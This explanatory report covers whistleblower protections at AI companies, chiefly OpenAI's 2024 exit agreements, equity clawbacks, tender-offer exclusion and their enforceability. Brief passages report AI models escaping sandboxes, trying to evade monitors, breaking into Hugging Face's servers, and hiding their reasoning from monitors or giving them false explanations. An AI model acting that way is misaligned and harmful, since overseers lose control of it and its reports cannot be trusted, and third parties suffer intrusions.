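# Whistleblower protections at AI companies: non-disparagement agreements, equity clawbacks and the right to warn about safety risks

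## What can stop an employee of an AI company from warning about a danger?

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish workers for such reports. In this report, AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Whistleblowing at these companies became a public issue in May 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI had made departing staff either promise never to criticise the company or give up equity they had already earned. Employees, companies and legislators have since argued over what a worker who sees a danger should be free to say, and to whom.

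### What insiders know

A company that trains a model usually learns what the model can do long before anyone else does, and much of what it learns stays inside the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that this knowledge includes what the systems can and cannot do, how well the safeguards work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak duties to share some of it with governments, and no duty to share any with civil society. California and the European Union have since introduced disclosure laws, so that complaint is partly out of date, but companies still know much more than outsiders do.

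*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The indicators changed between the two years, so the averages do not measure quite the same thing, but the index also found that some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to publish. Most developers release test results on capabilities and risks, but they tend to leave out the detail an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

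Incidents are even harder to see from outside. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of troubling model behaviour, many of them not public. Models had escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites and tried to get round the systems that monitor them. Some of the episodes come from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have hurt anyone. With hundreds of thousands of test runs, even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a very large count. Employees who work on the investigation can often tell which cases are alarming, but outsiders have no way to do so.

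Outsiders also can't count on hearing about alarming cases promptly. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The three help whistleblowers or have worked at an AI company, and they are arguing against self-regulation, so this account of the timing comes from advocates. If it is right, only people working for OpenAI could have warned the public earlier.

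### Contract

Two easily confused promises can restrict what an employee says. A non-disclosure agreement requires the employee to keep specified information confidential, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with true statements drawn from public information.

Suppose an engineer knows that a model failed a safety test and that the company never published the result. Her non-disclosure agreement forbids her to reveal it, but she can still say that she thinks the company is careless, as long as she gives away no secrets. A non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism too. A broad one would even stop her from pointing out an error in a safety report on the company's public website.

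Companies have ordinary reasons to want a promise of confidentiality. Details of how a model works are very valuable to competitors, and some would help an attacker. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. A promise not to disparage the company is much harder to defend on those grounds, because it covers statements that contain no secrets. The exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign in that period contained both promises.

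Employees who are unsure what a confidentiality agreement covers may also keep quiet about things it allows them to discuss. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on letting outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules, warns that staff may withhold information from the reviewers for fear of breaching their contracts. It recommends that management tell employees exactly what their obligations are and which information they are expected to share.

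### Money

Employees of AI companies receive a large part of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages under an agreed schedule, commonly over four years. Someone who receives 4,000 units on a plain four-year schedule and leaves after two and a half years keeps 2,500 and loses the unvested 1,500, as is normal when leaving any such job. In a clawback, the company cancels or takes back some of the 2,500 units that the employee has already earned.

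Even vested equity may be of little practical use while a company is private. Employees can't sell it on a stock exchange, and the company's rules usually limit private sales, so someone with millions of dollars in equity may be unable to use it to buy a house. Employees can sell in a tender offer, an organised opportunity for holders of a private company's equity to sell it. Fortune (2024), reporting on one such sale of OpenAI shares, noted that these offers matter more to technology workers now that fewer companies list their shares. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of shares in a single offer that valued the company at $852 billion.

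OpenAI itself was the buyer in that sale. Tender offers also come with criteria for who may take part. The criteria for the one that Fortune described seem to have been generous, since it was apparently open to three people who had left OpenAI to found its competitor Anthropic. But whoever sets the criteria could also exclude someone, and a former employee who fears being left out of the next sale has a reason to stay quiet even if no contract requires it.

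A stock market listing loosens this hold, but employees still have money at stake. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, though a junior engineer's holding could be very different. Insiders could not sell most of their equity at once. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the shares still under lock-up, a temporary ban on sales after a listing, in the billions. Meanwhile, the share price fell from $111.50 at the opening of trading to $88.30 by the end of the first week.

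An employee who holds equity in the company may reduce the value of her own savings and her colleagues' by warning of a serious danger. This gives her a reason to stay silent even if nobody threatens her. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* treats a rising company value as a kind of collective reward and lists it among the reasons staff censor themselves. Protection against clawbacks, however strict, does not remove this incentive.

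### Employment

Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions by prohibiting certain kinds of retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to a worker because of a report. Where no such law applies, an employer can usually dismiss someone for raising a concern and openly give that as the reason.

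Where a law does apply, the dispute is over the employer's motive, which is seldom easy to establish. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job.

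The public evidence does not settle who is right. One side can describe a conversation as a leak and the other can describe it as cooperation with an investigator. An at-will employer can act on its own interpretation first and may never have to defend it. Colleagues draw their conclusions before the dispute is resolved. The three wrote that they feared the company's handling of the affair had already made people less willing to speak freely about safety.

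### Where a warning can go

An employee who decides to speak still has to choose whom to tell. The employee's manager may be able to fix the problem the same day, but may also have made the decision that caused it. The board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, though it relies on the chief executive for most of its information about the company.

Outside the company, a regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, within the powers a statute gives it. A legislature can hold hearings and change the law. It may also badly need the information: Koch and his co-authors cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. An outside evaluator such as METR has the technical skill to judge whether a worry is well founded, which few regulators or legislators can do without help. But it has no power to compel a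 company, and it sees only what the company lets it see. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which companies are to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which means no court will enforce them.

A warning given to the press can reach the whole public, and it cannot be withdrawn once published. In November 2026 more than two dozen people, most of them unnamed, described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that the companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or give their monitors a false explanation. Anonymity protected these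 people from their employers, but it also kept readers from knowing how many had worked on the models and how many were repeating what they had heard. Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute the general worry and replied that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us."

Laws and company policies treat a warning differently depending on who receives it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, found that existing protections tend to apply only if the warning concerns a topic the law covers and the worker follows the established procedure for making it. A warning that meets both conditions is a protected disclosure. An employee may therefore be protected if she sends a memo to a regulator but unprotected if she sends the same memo to a newspaper.

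Protections also vary by law. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty US federal statutes besides the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress wrote for government employees. Some give workers only a right to sue after retaliation, while others add a financial reward. Public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and private companies build most of the leading models. Contractors may not be protected at all.

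### Dangers that break no law

The condition about topics causes the most trouble for AI. Most whistleblower laws protect reports that somebody has broken the law. An accountant who finds that her employer has lied to investors about its revenue fits that pattern, but a researcher who finds that a new model conceals its reasoning from the people testing it may not, because there may be no law against this or any law requiring the company to stop when it happens. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy. This could be dangerous and plainly breaks a promise, but it may be legal. The signatories of the 2024 letter made the same complaint about the risks that worried them most.

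A lawyer can sometimes fit such a case under an existing offence, for instance by arguing that the company misled investors or customers about its precautions. The researcher's protection then depends far more on what the company said in public than on how dangerous the model is.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators could cover a broader range of reports, perhaps borrowing from cybersecurity the idea of protecting people who report risks in good faith. That would close much of the gap, but disputed cases would be harder to decide. A judge can compare the facts of a reported crime with a statute, but for a reported danger the judge has to decide whether the fear was reasonable, and people who know the models well disagree about that. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think that researchers will find a way to control the most advanced models, while others are not convinced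 and say that the companies should stop training new ones.

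## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former employees silent?

OpenAI kept departing employees silent in two steps, which could be years apart. When people joined, they accepted equity papers that required them to sign a "general release" on leaving or lose their equity, including the part they had already earned. When they left, OpenAI sent them the release, and they found that it also banned them from criticising the company for life and required them to keep its terms secret. Refusing to sign was very expensive, and those who signed could not explain why they had gone quiet.

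### What employees accepted on joining

OpenAI's staff held units rather than ordinary shares, through companies named Aestas that OpenAI had set up to manage staff equity. Each unit was a claim on part of OpenAI's future profits. Many staff received more of their pay in units than in salary, according to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the exit agreements. The blogger thezvi reprinted her posts in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024).

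OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for employees' equity. A quarter of each grant vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Employees who left lost their unvested units, as usual, but they also had to deliver a general release of claims within sixty days. If they missed the deadline, all their units, vested or not, were treated as cancelled from the day they left, and they had to return any payments received on those units since then.

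A general release is normally a promise to give up legal claims against the other party, such as a claim for an unpaid bonus. The wording of OpenAI's Aestas agreement fits that meaning, since it refers to claims about matters up to the day of departure and does not mention what the person may say afterwards. An employee who read it carefully could reasonably have expected to give up some claims and nothing more. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. However, a later sentence required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI room to argue that it could decide what else the release contained.

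The same agreement contained another way to lose vested equity. OpenAI could reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero, but only after removing her as a member of Aestas on one of a few listed grounds. Piper's Vox article *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) described the power somewhat more broadly, as one OpenAI could use at its sole discretion against anyone it dismissed. An employee dismissed after raising an embarrassing concern might have feared two of the grounds, "Cause" and OpenAI's own good-faith view that keeping her as a member would be materially adverse to its interests. The terms of the individual grants, which thezvi also reprinted, mention only removal for cause.

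### What OpenAI asked them to sign on leaving

In the months before the exposure, OpenAI's exit papers began with a letter acknowledging the resignation (OpenAI, 2024). In it, the company reminded people with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. The accompanying contract, headed "General Release", had 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank.

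Companies that want a departing employee to promise silence commonly offer severance pay, and an employee who refuses is no worse off than before. In OpenAI's General Release, the stated benefit for signing was that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". This gave her nothing new unless her vested units were not fully hers until she signed. The equity papers support that reading, though a court might not have accepted it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later rejected it when he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop."

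Under the non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also covered statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, investors and affiliates, so a former employee could not publicly criticise Altman either. In a post that thezvi collected, Piper said she thought that even telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor could be a breach. The qualification about reputation might well excuse a private remark like that, but it would be little help to someone who wanted to warn the public, because a warning that a company is careless damages its reputation if people believe it.

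OpenAI's General Release still allowed the employee to give information to federal and state agencies and take part in their investigations, and she kept any rights that the law does not let people sign away. But she gave up any money she might have received from such an investigation, a term that featured in a later complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. She also gave up her existing claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed. If a court or agency ordered her to speak, she had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly in writing.

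Former employees who signed could still lose their equity if they later criticized the company, for as long as they held the units. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take the units back and recover damages and its legal costs. Disputes would go to arbitration, which replaces a trial and is usually private, so the public would probably not have heard about them.

### Seven days to decide

The equity documents gave departing employees sixty days to sign a release, but the release expired if they did not sign it within seven. Employees who missed the seven-day deadline did not lose their units before the sixty days ran out, but they depended on OpenAI to send another release in time.

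Piper found the seven-day limit in two of the cases she reviewed, and she published emails in Vox in which employees asked OpenAI for more time. When one asked for another week to go through the documents, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity", said this was true for everyone, and added that the company was "just doing things by the book."

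A week gave employees little time to find and consult a lawyer who understood profit units in a private company. The release nevertheless required them to declare that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and that they either had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual." According to Piper, most people gave in to it.

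### The threat to block sales

After one former employee refused to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. The later papers Vox obtained said that people with vested units who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Under OpenAI's Aestas agreement, holders needed the company's consent to transfer their units to anyone, and the company chose who could take part in a tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price. Anyone it excluded had no other way to turn their units into money while the company stayed private.

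As Piper pointed out, OpenAI could bar a critic from ever selling their equity and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes how OpenAI had used its discretion over share sales until then. It had held three rounds of sales since 2021, the last of which valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. People who had joined a competitor were excluded from the official offer and sold through separate deals with OpenAI or with investors it had approved.

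OpenAI told staff that it separated competitors' employees from other sellers because the law required it to give everyone in the same offer certain information, which in the past had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a fair reason for separate offers, but it does not explain why anyone should have to promise not to criticise the company in order to sell. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over resales of their equity.

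Former employees also worried about a clause that let OpenAI force them to sell their units at any time at "Fair Market Value". For each grant, they had filed a tax document listing its fair market value as $0, so they asked the company whether they could lose their units for nothing. The units' value could change after the grant, and OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. Still, former employees deciding whether to speak could rely only on the company's assurances about how it would use the clause.

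### Why the secrecy mattered

In paragraph 10 of OpenAI's General Release, the employee promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". This is a recursive clause, one that forbids revealing the agreement that contains it. She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but if one of them told anybody else, she would be in breach. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. Paragraph 10 covers only the agreement's terms and the sum involved, so a former employee could perhaps have admitted to signing something. But she could not have told the public that it stopped her from criticising OpenAI.

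The recursive clause kept the non-disparagement agreements secret, so the public could mistake former employees' silence for evidence in the company's favour. Suppose a hundred people leave a company, thirty of them think it is handling safety badly, and half of those thirty would say so in public if they were free to. Outsiders would then hear from about fifteen critics, or from none if all hundred had signed a non-disparagement clause. Anyone who knew about the clause would conclude nothing from the silence. Others would reason that if thirty people had been unhappy, a few would surely have complained, so the people who left must have been content.

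Former employees could still praise OpenAI, which made the bias worse. Rob Bensinger, as summarised by thezvi, argues that letting people say good things about a company but never bad things is a form of deception.

In the week before OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, resigned along with Jan Leike. The two had led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI, while Leike wrote only "I resigned." Readers spent several days guessing at what this meant, and they couldn't tell how freely either man was speaking. On 17 May, the day after his last day at work, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He was still well within the sixty days that the equity papers allowed for signing the exit agreement.

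Current employees often didn't know about the restrictions either. In June 2024 an employee who had just resigned wrote on OpenAI's internal chat that he was "shocked and angered" by the news about the clawback provisions, according to messages that CNBC saw. So at least some staff learned about their own exit terms from the press. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that the agreements kept hundreds of former employees from criticising the company, and that many current employees did not realise this.

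New recruits had the same difficulty, and it mattered more because they were deciding whether to join. A researcher with offers from two companies might ask people who had left each one what it was like to work there. A former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement could recommend the company, but a frank warning risked breaching the non-disparagement clause and a separate promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with prospective employees. Departing employees couldn't get advice from those who had left before them either, so each faced the seven-day deadline without knowing whether anyone had ever negotiated it.

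The recursive clause had one weakness. It bound only those who signed, so a single person who refused could reveal the whole arrangement.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left OpenAI by 18 April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the release. Press reports put his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and according to thezvi it made up 85% of his family's net worth. These figures imply that the family had roughly $350,000 apart from the equity.

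If he had signed, he would have kept units worth nearly $2 million. He could not have sold them at will, but earlier tender offers had a $2 million limit, so he might have been able to sell them all in one. In return, he could never again have criticised OpenAI or told anyone why. If he had broken the agreement, he could have lost any units he still held and had to pay OpenAI's legal fees.

By refusing, he risked losing every unit when the sixty days ended, which would have left the family with the $350,000. He would have been free to criticise the company in public but not to reveal its secrets, because people who left without signing were still bound by the confidentiality agreement they had accepted when hired.

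Piper did not name the person whom OpenAI threatened to exclude from tender offers. If OpenAI had excluded Kokotajlo in this way, he would still have owned nearly $2 million in units on paper, but he could not have sold them in a tender offer, or to a private buyer without OpenAI's consent. Until the company listed its shares or changed its mind, he would have had the same $350,000 to live on as if it had cancelled his units.

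Few people would choose as he did, and not only because of greed or fear. A former employee's honest criticism may be valuable to the public, but it is usually worth far less than $2 million to her. If she had nothing dramatic to report, she would be giving up most of her savings for the right to make an occasional critical remark. If hundreds of people each decide to stay silent for this reason, the public hears from none of them, even when their remarks together would have revealed a pattern.

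Kokotajlo appears to have kept his units in the end. Piper reported on 17 May that he had surrendered them, but within a week OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. If he left in mid-April, the sixty days had not yet run out. But when he refused to sign, he had good reason to think he would lose the money.

### The exposure and the reversal

Piper published her first article on Friday 17 May 2024. OpenAI had not replied before publication, but a spokesperson then sent her a statement saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to OpenAI understood this to be a policy change. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

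Altman apologised the next day in a post that thezvi reprints in full. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said that OpenAI had never used it and that it should never have been there. He added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He said his team had already been correcting the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement they had signed could contact him.

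This offer was of limited use to the people who most needed it, because former employees who wanted to criticise the company would have had to reveal that to Altman before they were free to do so. Piper wrote that many of the people she had talked to were afraid of Altman as well as of losing their equity. She said they wanted an unambiguous statement that they were free of the agreement and could sell at the next tender offer.

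On 22 May Vox published Piper's second article, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones. The same day, OpenAI told its staff it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," the company said.

OpenAI sent its memo reversing the policy to former employees on 23 May, six days after the first article. In a copy seen by CNBC (2024), OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units," whether or not the recipient had signed. The company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms, which barred former employees from luring away its staff or business contacts.

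### What the executives knew

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity may well be true. Piper named nobody who had lost any except Kokotajlo, who thought he had given up his units. But a company rarely has to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys, so the fact that OpenAI didn't cancel equity would be only weak evidence that the clause was harmless. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged in a message to staff that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote in a passage quoted by Vox, and he took the blame for the delay.

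That would put the discovery in about the second half of April 2024. The published emails refusing extra time are not dated precisely enough to contradict him, since Piper places one of them only in "this spring". They do show that the company was applying the policy until at least shortly before the discovery. By OpenAI's own account, its staff knew about the problem for roughly a month before the company contacted former employees about it. Piper and a colleague contacted OpenAI before the first article appeared, which gave the company another chance to tell former employees.

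It is harder to establish whether the executives could have been unaware of the terms for five years. Kwon signed the exit letter, which names him as general counsel and states the sixty-day condition in one plain sentence on its first page. The release has a signature block for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman signed OpenAI's Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and his is the only name on the signature page. He signed once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, under a power of attorney.

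Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the cancellation terms. They show that he had the opportunity to know, but his signature alone does not prove that he had read the terms. They are on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives often sign such agreements on their lawyers' advice without reading every clause. It is harder to believe that Kwon did not know, because the letter is short and its meaning is hard to miss. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer.

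In a declaration filed in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The declaration accompanied a brief that Markov and other former employees, including Kokotajlo (NBC San Diego), submitted in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief argued against OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

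Markov seems to have inferred this from the order of events. In The Decoder's account, Altman denied knowing about the agreements, documents with his signature then came to light, and "this course of events" convinced Markov that he had lied. The declaration is good evidence of how the affair damaged trust inside the company, but it adds little to what Piper had already published about Altman's knowledge. Markov was also working for Anthropic, a competitor, by then. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 after a trial over Musk's claim that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. So no court has decided what Altman knew about the exit terms.

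### What the reversal left out

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. There is some logic in this, since releasing the employee raises the question of whether the company is still bound by its own promise. But senior employees are the most likely to have the bargaining power to negotiate a mutual agreement, and they also tend to know the most. Outsiders could not tell which former employees had mutual agreements.

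*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted how few people had publicly confirmed that they were free to criticise the company, and proposed a remedy based on an older practice. Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data. If they received one, they could not say so, but they could remove the statement. A former employee can similarly declare that no agreement prevents her from criticising OpenAI. Once many former employees have done so, the silence of the others suggests that they may still be bound, although some may simply not want the attention.

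The memo also did not settle who could sell their equity. Piper's Vox article had urged OpenAI to promise never to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. A former employee emailed OpenAI in late May to ask much the same thing, and had received no answer when CNBC reported on it on 11 June. A spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. That statement did not define "eligible". Even at the same price, former employees are treated unequally if current employees may sell five times as much.

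OpenAI gave way on most of this later in June, the same month former employees published their open letter on the right to warn. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it set the same sales limit for current and former employees, let people who had gone to competitors take part in sales, and gave up its power to force a sale at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy. The new policy did not mention "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested equity to charity for a tax benefit. OpenAI could exclude former employees from these rounds.

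According to CNBC, OpenAI promised to remove only the forced redemption term from its contracts. Equal access to tender offers was a company policy, which OpenAI could later change without asking former employees. OpenAI applied the looser rules to a sale in December 2024, according to Fortune, and in August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported plans for a $6 billion sale that again included former employees as sellers. The planned sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, nearly six times its valuation in early 2024, so former employees who still held units had far more to lose if the company reversed the policy.

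## Could such agreements have been enforced?

OpenAI dropped its exit terms in May 2024 without a public court ruling on them, so any answer is a prediction. The company could probably have made departing employees give up ordinary legal claims in order to keep their equity units. It would have had trouble holding most of them to a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, which they first saw as they were leaving. No contract could lawfully have stopped them from reporting a securities violation to the SEC. But few employees could have worked this out without a lawyer, and a wrong guess might have cost them most of their savings.

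### Two documents, two states

California law governs OpenAI's General Release, and disputes over it would have gone to a private arbitrator in San Francisco. The units were interests in Aestas, LLC, a Delaware company. The leaked pages of OpenAI's Aestas agreement contain no choice-of-law clause, but courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to disputes over its members' rights. Most likely, then, Delaware law determined whether OpenAI could cancel someone's units, and California law determined whether that person's promise not to criticise the company was binding.

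Delaware courts are unusually willing to hold people to harsh contracts, while California protects employees more than most states do. An employee who lived and worked in California would therefore have tried to bring the whole dispute under California law. Section 925 of the state's Labor Code lets such employees reject a term that would deprive them of California's protection if the employer made the contract a condition of employment and the employee had no lawyer negotiating it. OpenAI might have replied that the units were an investment and not a condition of the job, but that would have been hard to argue when they made up more than half of many people's pay.

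### What OpenAI gave in return

In contract law, a promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Something the other side already owed does not count. Suppose a roofer agrees to do a job for $10,000 and then refuses to finish unless the owner also promises to recommend him to her neighbours. If she makes the promise, he usually can't enforce it, because he already owed her the finished roof.

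If an employee already owned her vested units, letting her keep them gave her nothing in return for her silence, and OpenAI could point to little else in the General Release as consideration. Paragraph 2 treats the units as the only monetary consideration. The employee gives up her claims against OpenAI, but OpenAI does not give up its claims against her or promise not to disparage her. The release lets her keep her vested units "if any", so an employee who left in her first year, before any units had vested, would have received nothing for signing.

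Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, accepted a similar argument in 2014. Potter Anderson's *Cigna Health and Life Ins. Co. v. Audax Health Sol'ns, Inc* summarises the case, in which stockholders had to sign a general release before they could collect the money due to them from a merger. The court held the release invalid for lack of consideration.

OpenAI would have argued that its employees never owned their units unconditionally, because the equity papers had required a release from the start. Altman has described this both ways. In May 2024 he wrote that vested equity is vested equity, but in August, in a post quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), he referred to provisions that had given OpenAI "the right (although it was never used)" to cancel vested equity. If OpenAI did have that right, letting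 an employee keep her units was worth something to her.

This answer applies only to the release of claims that the equity papers required. It does not explain what OpenAI gave in exchange for the non-disparagement clause or the recursive clause, unless "general release" covered those too.

A more recent Delaware case, *North American Fire v. Doorly*, concerned an executive who lost his equity units when his company dismissed him for cause. The company then tried to enforce the restrictions he had accepted in exchange for the units. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Doorly, Reaffirming Equity as Valid Consideration*, the Court of Chancery ruled in March 2025 that the restrictions no longer bound him because he had ended up with nothing. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture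 Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (Micheletti, Parker and West, 2026) explains that enforcing a forfeiture term in an equity agreement does not by itself undo the agreement. The test is what each side gave when they made the contract.

On that reasoning, an OpenAI employee who refused to sign the exit papers and lost her units would still have had to keep the promises in her equity agreement. But the same test would help an employee challenge the General Release, because OpenAI made that contract with her as she was leaving, when it may have had nothing new to give in return.

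Former employees with mutual agreements were in a weaker position. OpenAI had promised not to disparage them in return, and courts don't usually ask whether the two sides' promises were equally valuable. OpenAI left these agreements in place in May 2024, so it kept the ones it had the best chance of enforcing in court.

### What a "general release" covers

An employee could have argued that she had agreed to sign only an ordinary waiver of claims. OpenAI would have relied on the requirement that the release be in a form "acceptable to the Company". Nearby clauses of the Aestas agreement give some support to each side.

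When a member transfers units, the paperwork must be "reasonably satisfactory" to the company. The release clause omits "reasonably", so OpenAI could argue that it had more discretion there. But the release clause also omits "sole and absolute discretion", the words the drafters used where they wanted to give the company complete freedom, as in the clause on cancelling the units of members it had removed.

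The release clause also barred OpenAI from using the release to reduce a former member's rights over "actions or omissions that occur after" she left. The drafters were probably thinking of claims about OpenAI's later conduct, such as a failure to pay her what it owed. Even so, the limit suggests that the release was meant to settle the past. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the General Release, which allowed OpenAI to take back units because of something the employee said years later. OpenAI could reply that the drafters listed what a release must not do and left non-disparagement off the list.

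Delaware law also implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing in every such agreement, and the parties cannot waive it. An unlimited power to decide what is "acceptable" would have had absurd results, such as allowing OpenAI to ask a departing engineer for her house. A court would probably have looked for a narrower meaning, and the obvious candidate was the ordinary meaning of "general release".

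The argument is strongest for someone who had not yet signed. She could have offered OpenAI a plain release of claims within the sixty days and insisted that it was enough. Someone who had signed the longer document had agreed to its terms, so she would have needed to show that the agreement lacked consideration or that she was improperly pressured to sign.

### Deadlines and pressure

A contract signed under economic duress is voidable, so it binds the employee until she cancels it. She has to show that a wrongful threat left her no reasonable alternative to signing. Threatening to cancel property she already owns is wrongful, but threatening to enforce a condition she accepted when she joined usually isn't. The duress argument therefore depends heavily on whether she already owned the equity units.

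The emails that Vox published would have helped her, since they show the company refusing requests for more time while warning that her equity was at risk. Her declaration in paragraph 9 that she was signing without duress would not have settled the matter, because people under duress sign such declarations too. It would have been harder to show that she had no reasonable alternative, since OpenAI could say that she might have hired a lawyer and gone to court. She could answer that a week was too short for that, and that most of her wealth was in units she could not sell.

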